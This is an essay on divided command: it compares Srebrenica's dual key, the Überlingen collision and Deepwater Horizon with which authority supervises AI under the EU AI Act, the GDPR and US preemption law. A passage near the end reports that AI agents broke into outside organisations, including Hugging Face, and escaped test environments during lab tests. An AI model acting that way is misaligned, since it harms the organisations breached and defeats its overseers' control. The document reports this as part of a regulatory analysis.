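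But the most senior officials didn't hear about these requests. On 8 July they were at a meeting in Geneva, where nobody discussed the attack. The next day an aide told the Special Representative, the UN's senior civilian in the region, that no request for close air support had reached Zagreb. This was technically true, because officials in Sarajevo had turned the requests down. On 10 July a UN official briefed the Security Council without mentioning them. The official also said that Bosnian government troops had fired on a UN vehicle. Dutch soldiers had reported this by mistake, then worked out that a Serb tank was responsible and sent a correction.

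The decision on the evening of 10 July is easier to defend. It was getting dark, the fighting was confused and the Force Commander feared hitting friendly troops. The Dutch commander also reported that the battalion could hold its position and would rather have aircraft ready at 06:00. But the pilots could fly at night, and the Force Commander's staff had identified two tanks and some artillery as targets.

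By morning, the UN's own staff had two different plans in mind. The Dutch troops believed NATO would launch large air strikes at about 06:50, and took cover in their bunkers. Their superiors in Sarajevo and Zagreb thought the aircraft were available for close air support, and that the Dutch would call for it if the Serb attack resumed. Each side was waiting for the other, and the aircraft, which had been in the air since 06:00, eventually had to go back to Italy to refuel.

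When no strikes came, the battalion asked for close air support at 07:45. It seems to have sent a second request later that morning, which may have been delayed by half an hour in Tuzla. Accounts differ on whether a staff officer thought the request was incomplete, it was on the wrong form or the fax line had failed. The request reached Sarajevo at about 10:00 and Zagreb an hour later. The Special Representative finally signed a form that Sarajevo had sent two days earlier, so Zagreb had not needed the morning's paperwork.

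Serb soldiers raised their flag in the town at 14:07. About half an hour later, two NATO aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister asked for the air attacks to stop, and the UN agreed.

The confusion affected the town's other defenders too. At about midnight the Dutch commander had told local leaders to expect a massive air strike and to keep their fighters well away from the front line. Military experts consulted by the United Nations thought that these fighters could not have held out for long anyway. Over the following days Serb forces executed thousands of men and boys. In November 1999, the Red Cross still listed 7,336 people from Srebrenica as missing.

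### Why the UN did not act sooner

At Srebrenica, NATO had aircraft ready on 10 and 11 July and did not refuse to use them. Requests for air attacks stopped or slowed down inside the UN, where an officer in Sarajevo could block an attack just by not passing on the request. Although the arrangement formally had two vetoes, it had at least four in practice.

Annan gives four reasons for the UN's reluctance. Officials feared that bombing would make the UN a party to the war, that they would not be able to stop the bombing once it began, that it would disrupt humanitarian aid and that Serb forces would retaliate against peacekeepers. The last fear was well founded, because Serb forces had taken UN hostages again in May and June 1995. Annan nevertheless concludes that close air support was clearly justified, even under the strictest reading of the UN's mandate.

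Governments also influenced the decisions from outside the formal chain. A conference transcript published by YU Historija describes a pause in bombing at the end of May 1995, which Anthony Lake, President Bill Clinton's adviser, told him about on 29 May. At a conference in The Hague organised by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister in 1995, said that nobody had told the Dutch government about this American, French and British pause. The YU Historija transcript also quotes an instruction from the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier, that the mandate was "secondary to the security of UN personnel".

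Annan found no evidence that anyone had promised the Serbs an end to air attacks in return for the hostages' release. The two accounts are compatible, because governments can stop bombing without making a deal with the Serbs. But if Voorhoeve was right, the government whose soldiers most needed air support did not know that its allies had agreed to withhold it.

Earlier air attacks might have saved the town. Serb documents and officials suggest that the attackers at first wanted only part of the enclave and decided to take all of it when they met little resistance. But the Dutch commander warned on 9 July that the Serbs would respond to any air attack with an artillery barrage that aircraft probably couldn't prevent.

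### Moving the UN's key

The UN and NATO kept the dual-key arrangement after Srebrenica but changed who held the UN's key. Ministers from 15 countries met in London on 21 July, and NATO then decided that air strikes could begin if the UN and NATO military commanders both judged that a safe area was under serious threat. The Secretary-General delegated the UN's decision to the Force Commander, who no longer needed a civilian official's approval. The Special Representative objected that this made air strikes almost automatic, but the Secretary-General went ahead.

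On 28 August, shortly after 11:00, a Serb mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. The Force Commander was away, so the UN commander in Sarajevo, General Rupert Smith, held the key. Smith turned it at about 20:00 without consulting his superiors or the governments that had supplied the troops. Part of the nine-hour delay was deliberate, because Smith wanted a UN unit that was crossing Serb-held territory to get out before the Serbs suspected anything. NATO started bombing at 03:00 on 30 August.

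The shorter chain of command made decisions easier, but much else had changed since July. The UN had spent two months moving peacekeepers out of places where Serb forces could capture them. It also had a new force with heavy guns, and the main governments were more willing to fight. The same procedure might have achieved little in 1994, when the general in Smith's position opposed wider bombing.

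The new procedure also had disadvantages for the UN. Its headquarters heard about Smith's decision six hours late. The old rules had let either organisation prevent an attack, but these strikes were to continue until both commanders agreed that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, so neither could call them off alone. The Special Representative told the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic, that UN officials could not stop the strikes.

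### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching the same point at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One was a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Both aircraft also had TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS computers coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. At the time, controllers learned about these instructions only if a pilot radioed them.

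The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The BFU is Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic; the aircraft are about 10 nautical miles apart |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew is already starting its descent |
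| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is telling them to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |
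| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew could not follow both the controller's instruction to descend and the TCAS instruction to climb. But either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both aircraft had followed it. Under the controller's plan, the Boeing would have stayed level at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev followed the controller's plan and the Boeing followed the TCAS plan, so both descended.

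### What the manuals told the pilots

The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited pilots from manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. However, the BFU found that the manual's description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. A pilot could therefore find support in the manual for following either TCAS or the controller. The manual was much clearer about what to do if TCAS and the system that warns of approaching ground gave instructions at the same time: the ground warning took priority.

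In the Boeing's training manual, manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction was only "not recommended". Under international rules, the pilot remained responsible for taking whatever action would best prevent a collision. The BFU concluded that the rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that these faults had carried over into national rules and company manuals.

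Under Russia's published rules, if two aircraft were on a collision course at the same height, the pilot who saw the other on the left had to descend. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so this rule would also have required the Tupolev to descend. It did not apply over Germany, and nothing in the cockpit recording suggests that the crew was thinking about it. But pilots who had trained under it may have found the controller's instruction to descend more natural.

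Even on the Tupolev, it was slightly unclear who was in command. The airline's papers listed the pilot in the left seat as commander, while the Russian aviation ministry's papers listed the instructor in the right seat. The BFU decided that the instructor was in command. The copilot who twice questioned the descent was sitting behind them and had no official duties on the flight. None of the pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and according to the airline, none had received a TCAS instruction on a real flight.

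Conflicting instructions were only one cause of the accident. The controller noticed the danger too late, while working alone at two desks and guiding a third aircraft in to land. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers at the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled a visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

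### Giving the automatic instruction priority

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller told them to do the opposite. In 2004 it also asked for uniform rules forbidding pilots to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to obey TCAS over a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who hears that a crew is following TCAS must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

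According to a passage of the BFU's report quoted by FlightGlobal, TCAS is "a last line of defence" and its design allows only one response, which is to follow it. The instruction to one crew is safe only if the other crew follows its own, so a pilot who disobeys for a sensible reason can steer into an aircraft whose crew is obeying. The rule to follow TCAS over a controller doesn't assume that software generally has better judgement.

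A clear rule can still fail in practice. In a later near miss involving Swiss air traffic control, one crew began to follow TCAS but then went back to the controller's instructions. Investigators found that this created a high risk of collision.

The BFU also wanted TCAS to send its instructions automatically to controllers' screens. Under the new rule, pilots know which instruction to follow, but a controller who doesn't know about a TCAS instruction can still contradict it.

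### Ship's master or installation manager?

Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that could move under its own power, which made it both a vessel and an oil installation. Its owner, Transocean, put the offshore installation manager in charge while the rig was connected to a well. The master, or captain, was in charge when the rig was moving between locations or in an emergency.

On 20 April 2010 the rig Deepwater Horizon was working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico when gas escaped from the well and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died, and the rig sank two days later.

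The rule clearly put the master in charge of an emergency. But command had to change hands during the emergency itself, and somebody had to recognise that it had. The US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation report found that command did not transfer immediately. The master asked the installation manager for permission to use the emergency disconnect system, which was supposed to release the rig from the well. When a crew member activated the system several minutes after the first explosion, the rig did not come free.

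The hesitation may not have changed the outcome, because the explosions had probably already damaged the cables between the rig and the equipment on the seabed. Deepwater Horizon is therefore good evidence that a planned transfer of command can fail, but weaker evidence that divided command caused deaths.

The Coast Guard traced the arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig. The error gave the rig a classification that permitted two commanders. This made no difference during ordinary drilling, so nobody had much reason to question it before the explosion.

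Outside oversight was also divided. The Marshall Islands, the rig's flag state (country of registration), was responsible for checking that the rig was safe as a vessel. It delegated all its inspections to private companies called classification societies and did not send its own inspectors to check their work. The Coast Guard did only limited checks because the rig was foreign-registered. Another American agency, the Minerals Management Service, regulated the drilling and the well equipment. A fault in the well could set fire to the vessel, but no agency was responsible for examining both.

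The Coast Guard's investigators wrote that the Marshall Islands had effectively abdicated its duty to inspect the rig. They also called the Coast Guard's own oversight of foreign rigs too limited. They recommended clearly designating who is in charge, both in normal operation and in emergencies. The American government separately broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety, and gave the safety work to a new agency.

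### Three causes with different remedies

Unclear priority did the most harm at Überlingen, where the crew had to decide within seconds which instruction to follow. The remedy was to rank the two instructions in advance. Deepwater Horizon had a ranking, but it depended on the rig's status, and the master apparently wasn't sure that the status had changed. A ranking is safer if it stays the same in an emergency or changes only on an unmistakable signal.

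Delay was a larger part of the trouble in Bosnia. Everyone knew that the UN and NATO both had to agree, so stating the rule more clearly would have helped very little. The UN sped up its decision by removing levels of approval. In 1918, Trotsky had tried limiting the grounds on which a commissar could hold up an order, but this relied on frightened people using their power with restraint.

Lost information is a harder problem, and having a single commander would not have been enough to prevent it. A single commander in Zagreb would still not have known about requests that stopped in Sarajevo, and the Zurich controller would still have missed the Boeing's radio message. Each commander needs to see the other's orders and know whether anyone has acted on them. The regulators of California's robotaxis also had difficulty with this.

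These cases can't show how often divided command fails, because people investigate disasters and rarely write long reports about commanders who worked well together. Even at Gorazde, air attacks approved under the two-key system stopped the shelling for a time.

### Where the comparison with software is weak

Soviet leaders appointed commissars largely because they feared that commanders would betray them. An AI regulator usually worries about mistakes, negligence or a company's commercial interests, and it rarely has to approve individual actions. Commanders and commissars also worked in fear of arrest, and such fear can make people avoid decisions no matter who has authority. A regulator that had to approve each model update before the company could install it would be a closer comparison.

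In Bosnia, the UN and NATO both had to approve an attack. If either withheld approval, there was no attack, which was usually safer for the peacekeepers but not for the people of Srebrenica. By contrast, if two authorities had to agree to stop an AI system already in public use, it would keep running until they did. Software can check two electronic permissions almost instantly, but this saves little time if each authority has to hold a meeting before giving permission.

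Überlingen is the closest case, because a person and an automatic system, TCAS, gave opposite instructions. But the crew could not stop in mid-air while someone settled the disagreement. An operator can often pause a chatbot or send its work to a person, though this is less often possible with a system driving a car. TCAS also does one narrow job and coordinates with the other aircraft, so the rule that pilots must obey it is a poor argument for letting a general-purpose AI system overrule its operator.

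On the Deepwater Horizon, the master and the installation manager worked for the same company and could speak to each other directly. An AI system's provider and deployer may be in different countries, with only a support line and a contract between them. They may also disagree about whether an emergency has begun, since a faulty model can give bad answers for weeks without anything as obvious as an explosion. But they can usually practise transferring control far more cheaply than an oil rig's crew can.

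The remedies also depended on someone with authority over both sides, or on an agreement between them. The Soviet leadership could abolish the commissars by decree, and ICAO's member states already had a forum for agreeing on rules for pilots and controllers. The UN and NATO had no common superior, but many governments had influence in both. Two countries that give conflicting orders about one AI system may have no comparable way to resolve the conflict.

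## How does the European Union decide which authority acts?

European Union laws determine which authority acts on an AI system and, for some disagreements, who makes the final decision. The AI Act mostly divides supervision by sector, but it reserves supervision of many of the best-known chatbots for one central body, the AI Office. The GDPR puts one national authority in charge of each company's cross-border cases and lets the other authorities outvote it.

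The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission itself.

### Existing regulators keep their sectors

Each member state names its own market surveillance authorities to enforce the AI Act. Article 74 gives much of this work to regulators that already supervise the relevant sector. The table summarises the current text in the European Commission's *Article 74*.

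| High-risk AI system | Usual authority under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy | The authority that already checks that product |
| Supplied or used by a bank or other regulated financial institution, in direct connection with its financial services | The national financial supervisor |
| For policing, border control, courts or elections | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence |
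| Used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator |
| Other high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | Whichever authority the country has chosen |

A bank's supervisor already inspects the bank, so it can include the bank's AI in its existing checks. The Act's preamble, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives much the same reason.

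Countries can choose an authority other than the usual one for products or banks, provided the two coordinate. A company that sells the same credit tool in two countries might therefore deal with a financial supervisor in one and a general AI regulator in the other.

If a high-risk system presents a serious risk in two or more countries, their authorities can investigate it together, with the AI Office coordinating. If one country restricts a system and another objects, Article 81 lets the Commission decide whether the restriction was justified. All the other countries then have to restrict the system too, unless the Commission finds the restriction unjustified, in which case the first country has to lift it.

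### When the AI Office takes over

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind popular chatbots. The Commission alone supervises the companies that develop such models. Article 75 extends its role to some systems built on them.

The AI Act's original Article 75 let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. It did not exclude national authorities, as the old wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, made the Office "exclusively competent" in two situations, so national authorities can't enforce the Act against providers in those situations.

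The AI Office takes over if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. Including the whole group stops a company from choosing its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists four exceptions, which leave these systems to national authorities:

- systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery
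- systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions, where Article 74 gives them a supervisor of their own
- systems that help courts to administer justice

The AI Office also takes over if the system is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This applies no matter who developed the model.

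The four exceptions apply only to the same-developer rule, so the same feature could be overseen by different authorities depending on where it is offered. Suppose a very large platform adds a feature that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer, and the feature counts as a medical device. On the wording of Article 75, the AI Office would enforce the AI Act against the platform, while the national device authority would still enforce medical device law. If the same feature were in a separate app, the national authority would enforce both laws, and it's not obvious that patients would benefit from the difference.

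### Why the user of a system may have a different supervisor

The AI Office has exclusive power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities oversee all other deployers.

Suppose a school in Lyon uses an exam-marking tool from a laboratory that also trained the underlying model. The laboratory answers to the AI Office, and the school answers to a French authority. If the tool gives low marks to pupils who write in short sentences, the AI Office can order the laboratory to correct it. The French authority can order the school to stop relying on the marks or to have a properly trained teacher check them, but it can't order the laboratory to change the tool.

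This division makes some practical sense. A fault in the tool probably affects schools across the EU, and the AI Office already has information about the underlying model. A school that never trained its teachers is a local problem, and an office in Brussels could hardly inspect every school in Europe.

Having a separate supervisor for each party works less well if nobody knows who caused the problem. The laboratory might blame the school's settings and the school might blame the model, but each supervisor can investigate only its own party's role.

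The supervisor can also change if the school does more than use a finished tool. If it sets up a general chatbot to mark exams, it can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The model's developer would then no longer be the system's provider, so a national authority would probably supervise the school as both provider and user. This isn't certain, because Article 75 refers to who "developed" the system, and the laboratory's lawyers might read that word differently from the school's.

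### Requests, deadlines and notices

If the French authority suspects that the laboratory has broken the AI Act, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The authority sends the request through France's single point of contact and must name the company, describe the facts and the suspected breach, and give good reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, the Office must either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it does not. If it goes ahead, it must keep the French contact informed.

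The four-month limit applies only to that first answer, and the case itself has no deadline. By comparison, Malaysia blocked Grok and restored it within 12 days. The French authority could still act against the school while the case is open, which may protect pupils in Lyon but not elsewhere.

A different procedure applies when a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system within its own field because it can't get information about the underlying general-purpose model. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then has at most 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. This could help a lot, but an investigator who has never seen the documents may not know what the Office has left out.

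The AI Office also has to notify national authorities, and consult them where appropriate, before it restricts a system or removes it from their market. This right is much weaker than the UN's key in Bosnia, because a national authority that disagrees can't stop the decision. But the notice does give the authority some time to warn schools or hospitals that depend on the system.

### What the AI Office can do to a company

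Article 75a sets out the AI Office's powers over the systems reserved for it. The Office can request information informally, in which case the company may decline to answer but can be fined for a misleading reply. It can also compel an answer by formal decision. It can order a company to give access to its system and explain how the system works. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

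In some countries, inspectors need a judge's permission to enter premises. The judge can check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. This prevents courts in the 27 member states from reaching different conclusions about the same investigation.

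The AI Office can also order a company to keep data. Such an order would probably be easier to reconcile with the GDPR than the American order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations, because the duty to keep the data would come from EU law.

Before finding that a company has broken the Act, the Office must send it preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and if the Office accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise it can order changes and impose fines. It can also charge a company that keeps disobeying up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

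### Three systems under the rules

The table applies the rules to three invented systems. It covers only the AI Act until the last row.

| | Laboratory's own chatbot | Bank's credit-scoring tool, built on another firm's model | AI medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model underneath | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office, if there is such a model |
| Provider of the system | AI Office | Financial supervisor | Medical device authority |
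| Deployer | National authority, unless it belongs to the laboratory's group | Financial supervisor, since the bank is also the deployer | Medical device authority |
| Start of the high-risk duties | None for ordinary chat | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Use of personal data | Data protection authority | Data protection authority | Data protection authority |

**The chatbot** is the simplest case. One company developed the model and the system, so the AI Office supervises both. Some duties already apply. For example, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But a travel company that builds its own booking assistant on the same model is that assistant's provider and answers to a national authority.

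**The credit-scoring tool** is high-risk because it affects whether people can borrow money. The bank built it on another developer's model, so the same-developer rule doesn't apply, and Article 74 makes the financial supervisor responsible. If the supervisor needs to know how the model behaves, it can use the 30-day procedure. As the provider of a system built on that model, the bank can complain to the Commission if the model's developer withholds information that the Act requires it to share.

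Even if the bank trained its own model, the AI Office would not supervise it, because of the exception for financial institutions. But if the bank bought a finished scoring tool from a laboratory that had also trained the model, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory, and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank's use of the tool.

If the AI system is a medical device, such as the X-ray tool in the earlier hospital example, the authority that checks medical devices also enforces the AI Act, even if the supplier trained a general-purpose model for the tool. If medical device law already has an equivalent procedure for dealing with a dangerous product, that procedure replaces the AI Act's. The hospital and the supplier would then answer to the same kind of authority, though possibly in different countries.

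Machinery used to come under the same arrangement as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. A manufacturer of robotic saws should then have most of its AI duties in one law. Legislators can reduce overlap this way in any sector, but each new exception makes it harder to work out which authority covers what.

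### Privacy and platform law still apply

The AI Office has exclusive authority only over duties under the AI Act. The Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, apart from limited provisions such as one that allows the use of sensitive data to check for bias. Consumer protection and product safety laws also still apply. The AI Office therefore oversees Grok inside X alongside the Commission's platform regulators and the Irish privacy regulator.

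The preamble to the Digital Omnibus explains how the Commission should coordinate the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. For an AI system inside a very large platform, the Commission should start with the risk assessment that the platform already has to produce under the Digital Services Act. Authorities should also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total is proportionate.

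Sharing evidence is harder because, according to the preamble, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Commission staff could therefore have a document from their platform investigation that proves a breach of the AI Act and still have to ask the company for it again. This rule protects companies from open-ended searches, but it reduces the advantage of having one institution enforce both laws.

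### One lead authority for privacy

If a company handles personal data in several EU countries, Article 56 of the GDPR instead gives the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For many American technology companies, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. Authorities in other countries whose residents are affected still have a say.

Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority accepts the objection, it revises the draft, and the others have two weeks to object to the new version. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes an authority from every member state.

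Article 65 lets the board settle the dispute with a binding decision. The board needs a two-thirds majority within one month, or two months in a complex case. If it can't reach that majority, it has another two weeks to decide by a simple majority, with the chair breaking a tie. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling, even if it voted against it.

The Irish decision on WhatsApp in 2021 shows how much this procedure can change a draft decision. The Irish regulator had opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether the messaging service told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later, it sent the other authorities a draft with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight objected, and months of discussion produced no agreement. In July 2021, the board found additional breaches and told the Irish regulator to raise the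 fine. The regulator announced a fine of €225 million that September.

The other authorities clearly had power over the Irish one, so a company in a country with a lenient regulator can't assume that the regulator will have the final say. This doesn't prove that €225 million was the right fine, and WhatsApp challenged the decision in court.

The procedure corrects a lenient lead authority much better than a slow one, because the other authorities can object only after the lead authority produces a draft. The Irish inquiry took about two years to reach that stage, and the board then settled the dispute in less than two months. In an emergency, however, Article 66 lets another authority impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months.

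### When one authority applies another's law

An authority sometimes has to decide a question under a law that another authority enforces. The leading case is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, which the Court of Justice decided in July 2023. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had ordered Facebook to stop combining its users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites unless the users consented. It considered the practice an abuse of Facebook's market power, partly because the practice broke the GDPR.

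The Court of Justice has ruled that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of market power. Meta, Facebook's owner, had argued that a competition authority had no power to enforce privacy law, particularly since the Irish regulator was in charge of Meta's privacy cases. The Court held that a competition authority making such a finding doesn't replace the privacy regulator, because it is still enforcing competition law.

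But the court also required the authorities to cooperate. The competition authority must check whether a privacy regulator or the Court of Justice has ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it can't contradict that ruling, although it can draw its own conclusions about competition. If it is unsure what a ruling means, or if a privacy regulator is already investigating, it has to consult the regulator. If the regulator has no objection, or doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority can continue.

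The Bundeskartellamt had contacted German privacy regulators and the Irish one before it acted. None of them was investigating similar facts, and none objected.

Suppose a financial supervisor examines the bank's credit tool and suspects that the bank trained it on unlawfully collected data. The judgment concerned a competition authority, but the court relied on a general duty of sincere cooperation between EU and national authorities, so the supervisor would be wise to follow the same steps. It would look for an existing privacy ruling and follow it, or ask the privacy authority if there is none. It could then decide whether the tool breaks the AI Act without giving the bank a conflicting interpretation of the GDPR.

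### Arguments over central supervision

The Commission has a good argument for supervising the laboratories centrally. A popular chatbot is nearly the same in Lisbon and Helsinki, and 27 authorities would otherwise ask its developer for much the same documents and perhaps reach different conclusions. The AI Office already supervises the models, so it should be able to tell whether a fault comes from the model or from the product around it. Many countries were also late in setting up their own authorities, as the preamble to the Digital Omnibus acknowledges.

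In January 2026, the two European data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, published a joint opinion on the proposal. They wanted the law to define more clearly which models trigger the AI Office's exclusive competence, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys. They also wanted confirmation that privacy regulators would keep their independence and their power to obtain information.

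Their more serious worry was that the AI Office might do nothing. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports their warning that national authorities might then be unable to act, because the AI Office's competence is exclusive. The final law still has this weakness, since the AI Office must give reasons for refusing a national authority's request, but the refusal does not return the power to that authority. Under the GDPR, other authorities can outvote the lead authority once it has drafted a decision, but the AI Act has no equivalent vote on how the AI Office handles the systems reserved for it.

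The data protection bodies did better on independence. The amended Article 77 confirms that bodies protecting fundamental rights keep their own powers, and the preamble adds that they can still request information directly from companies. The data protection bodies had also asked for the law's articles, not just its preamble, to state explicitly that the AI Office can't supervise systems used by EU institutions. Article 74 names the EDPS as the authority for those institutions, but only the preamble explicitly limits the AI Office.

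National governments were more successful. Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission's ambitions to simplify AI Act* described the negotiations as already confrontational in January 2026. One note from the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, removed critical infrastructure from the AI Office's competence, and another extended the exceptions to law enforcement, border control, courts and finance. All of these exceptions are in the final law in some form. Governments seem to have accepted central supervision of commercial chatbots more readily than of their police and power grids.

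The arrangement seems sensible for the laboratories' own products, as long as the AI Office has enough people to do the work. The law requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. A stronger right for national authorities to act in an emergency would have answered much of the data protection bodies' objection. The GDPR already includes such a right, and it has not stopped the lead authority system from working.

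### The first uses of the new powers

The AI Office's exclusive competence and its new powers over AI systems took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect the same day, and it has used those powers first.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

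The Commission has not named the recipients, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, and that the Office considered these insufficient.

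Those requests raise the question of whether any authority can act under the AI Act. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore argue that it doesn't cover a model that escapes during a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act starts to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example.

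The lawyers' reading fits the text more naturally, since escaping does not put a model on the market. The Commission's reading would avoid a large gap in oversight, because a developer's most capable and least tested models are often the ones it hasn't released. A court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, national computer crime laws would still apply to the break-ins, but the AI Office could not use the AI Act to supervise the tests.

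People who don't know which authority is responsible can start with the AI Office. Its online complaints tool covers the systems it supervises, and the office can forward a complaint to a national authority, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Complainants must give their name and contact details.

All the known requests concern model developers. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the AI Office had not used Article 75a against the provider of an AI system, and no national authority had used the four-month procedure. The high-risk duties, which would probably cause many of the disputes over who is in charge, have not started yet.

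## Can US federal authority displace state AI rules?

The United States has no counterpart to the EU AI Act, and no general law specifies which authority supervises which AI system. States have written most of the AI rules. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried to override many of them, mostly without help from Congress.

The doctrine of preemption determines whether federal authority can displace state AI rules. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". A federal official who wants to displace a state rule therefore has to point to a statute, a regulation that Congress authorised or the Constitution itself, and not just a president's preference for fewer rules.

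### Four forms of preemption

Congress can expressly preempt state law by writing into a statute that states may not regulate something. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts, expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. In August 2025, a federal judge in California relied on Section 230 to strike down a state law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election material.

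Field preemption applies when federal regulation leaves no room for state regulation. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) gives nuclear safety as an example. A state can't add its own reactor safety rule even if a power company could easily follow it.

Impossibility preemption covers direct conflicts. Obstacle preemption extends to state laws that a company could obey alongside federal law but that would frustrate what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts. Honda could have met both the federal rules and the duty the driver claimed by fitting airbags, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim because federal regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices.

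When courts consider the obstacle argument, they look for a conflict with the aims of Congress, or of an agency acting under a statute. An administration that wants light regulation will find this argument the most tempting, since almost any strict state rule gets in the way of that goal, but the administration's goal alone is not enough. Courts also assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. The law firm Benesch, writing on Mondaq, expects this assumption to protect many state AI laws, because states have based them on those powers and aimed them at specific harms.

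### Avocados and drug labels

The Supreme Court set a demanding test for impossibility in *Florida Lime and Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963). California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil, its measure of ripeness. Federal rules for Florida avocados used picking dates, weights and sizes instead, so some fruit passed the federal test and failed California's. The court ruled 5–4 that the growers could obey both, since there was no evidence that they couldn't leave the fruit on the trees longer. It gave a hypothetical federal ban on picking avocados with more than 7% oil as an example of real impossibility.

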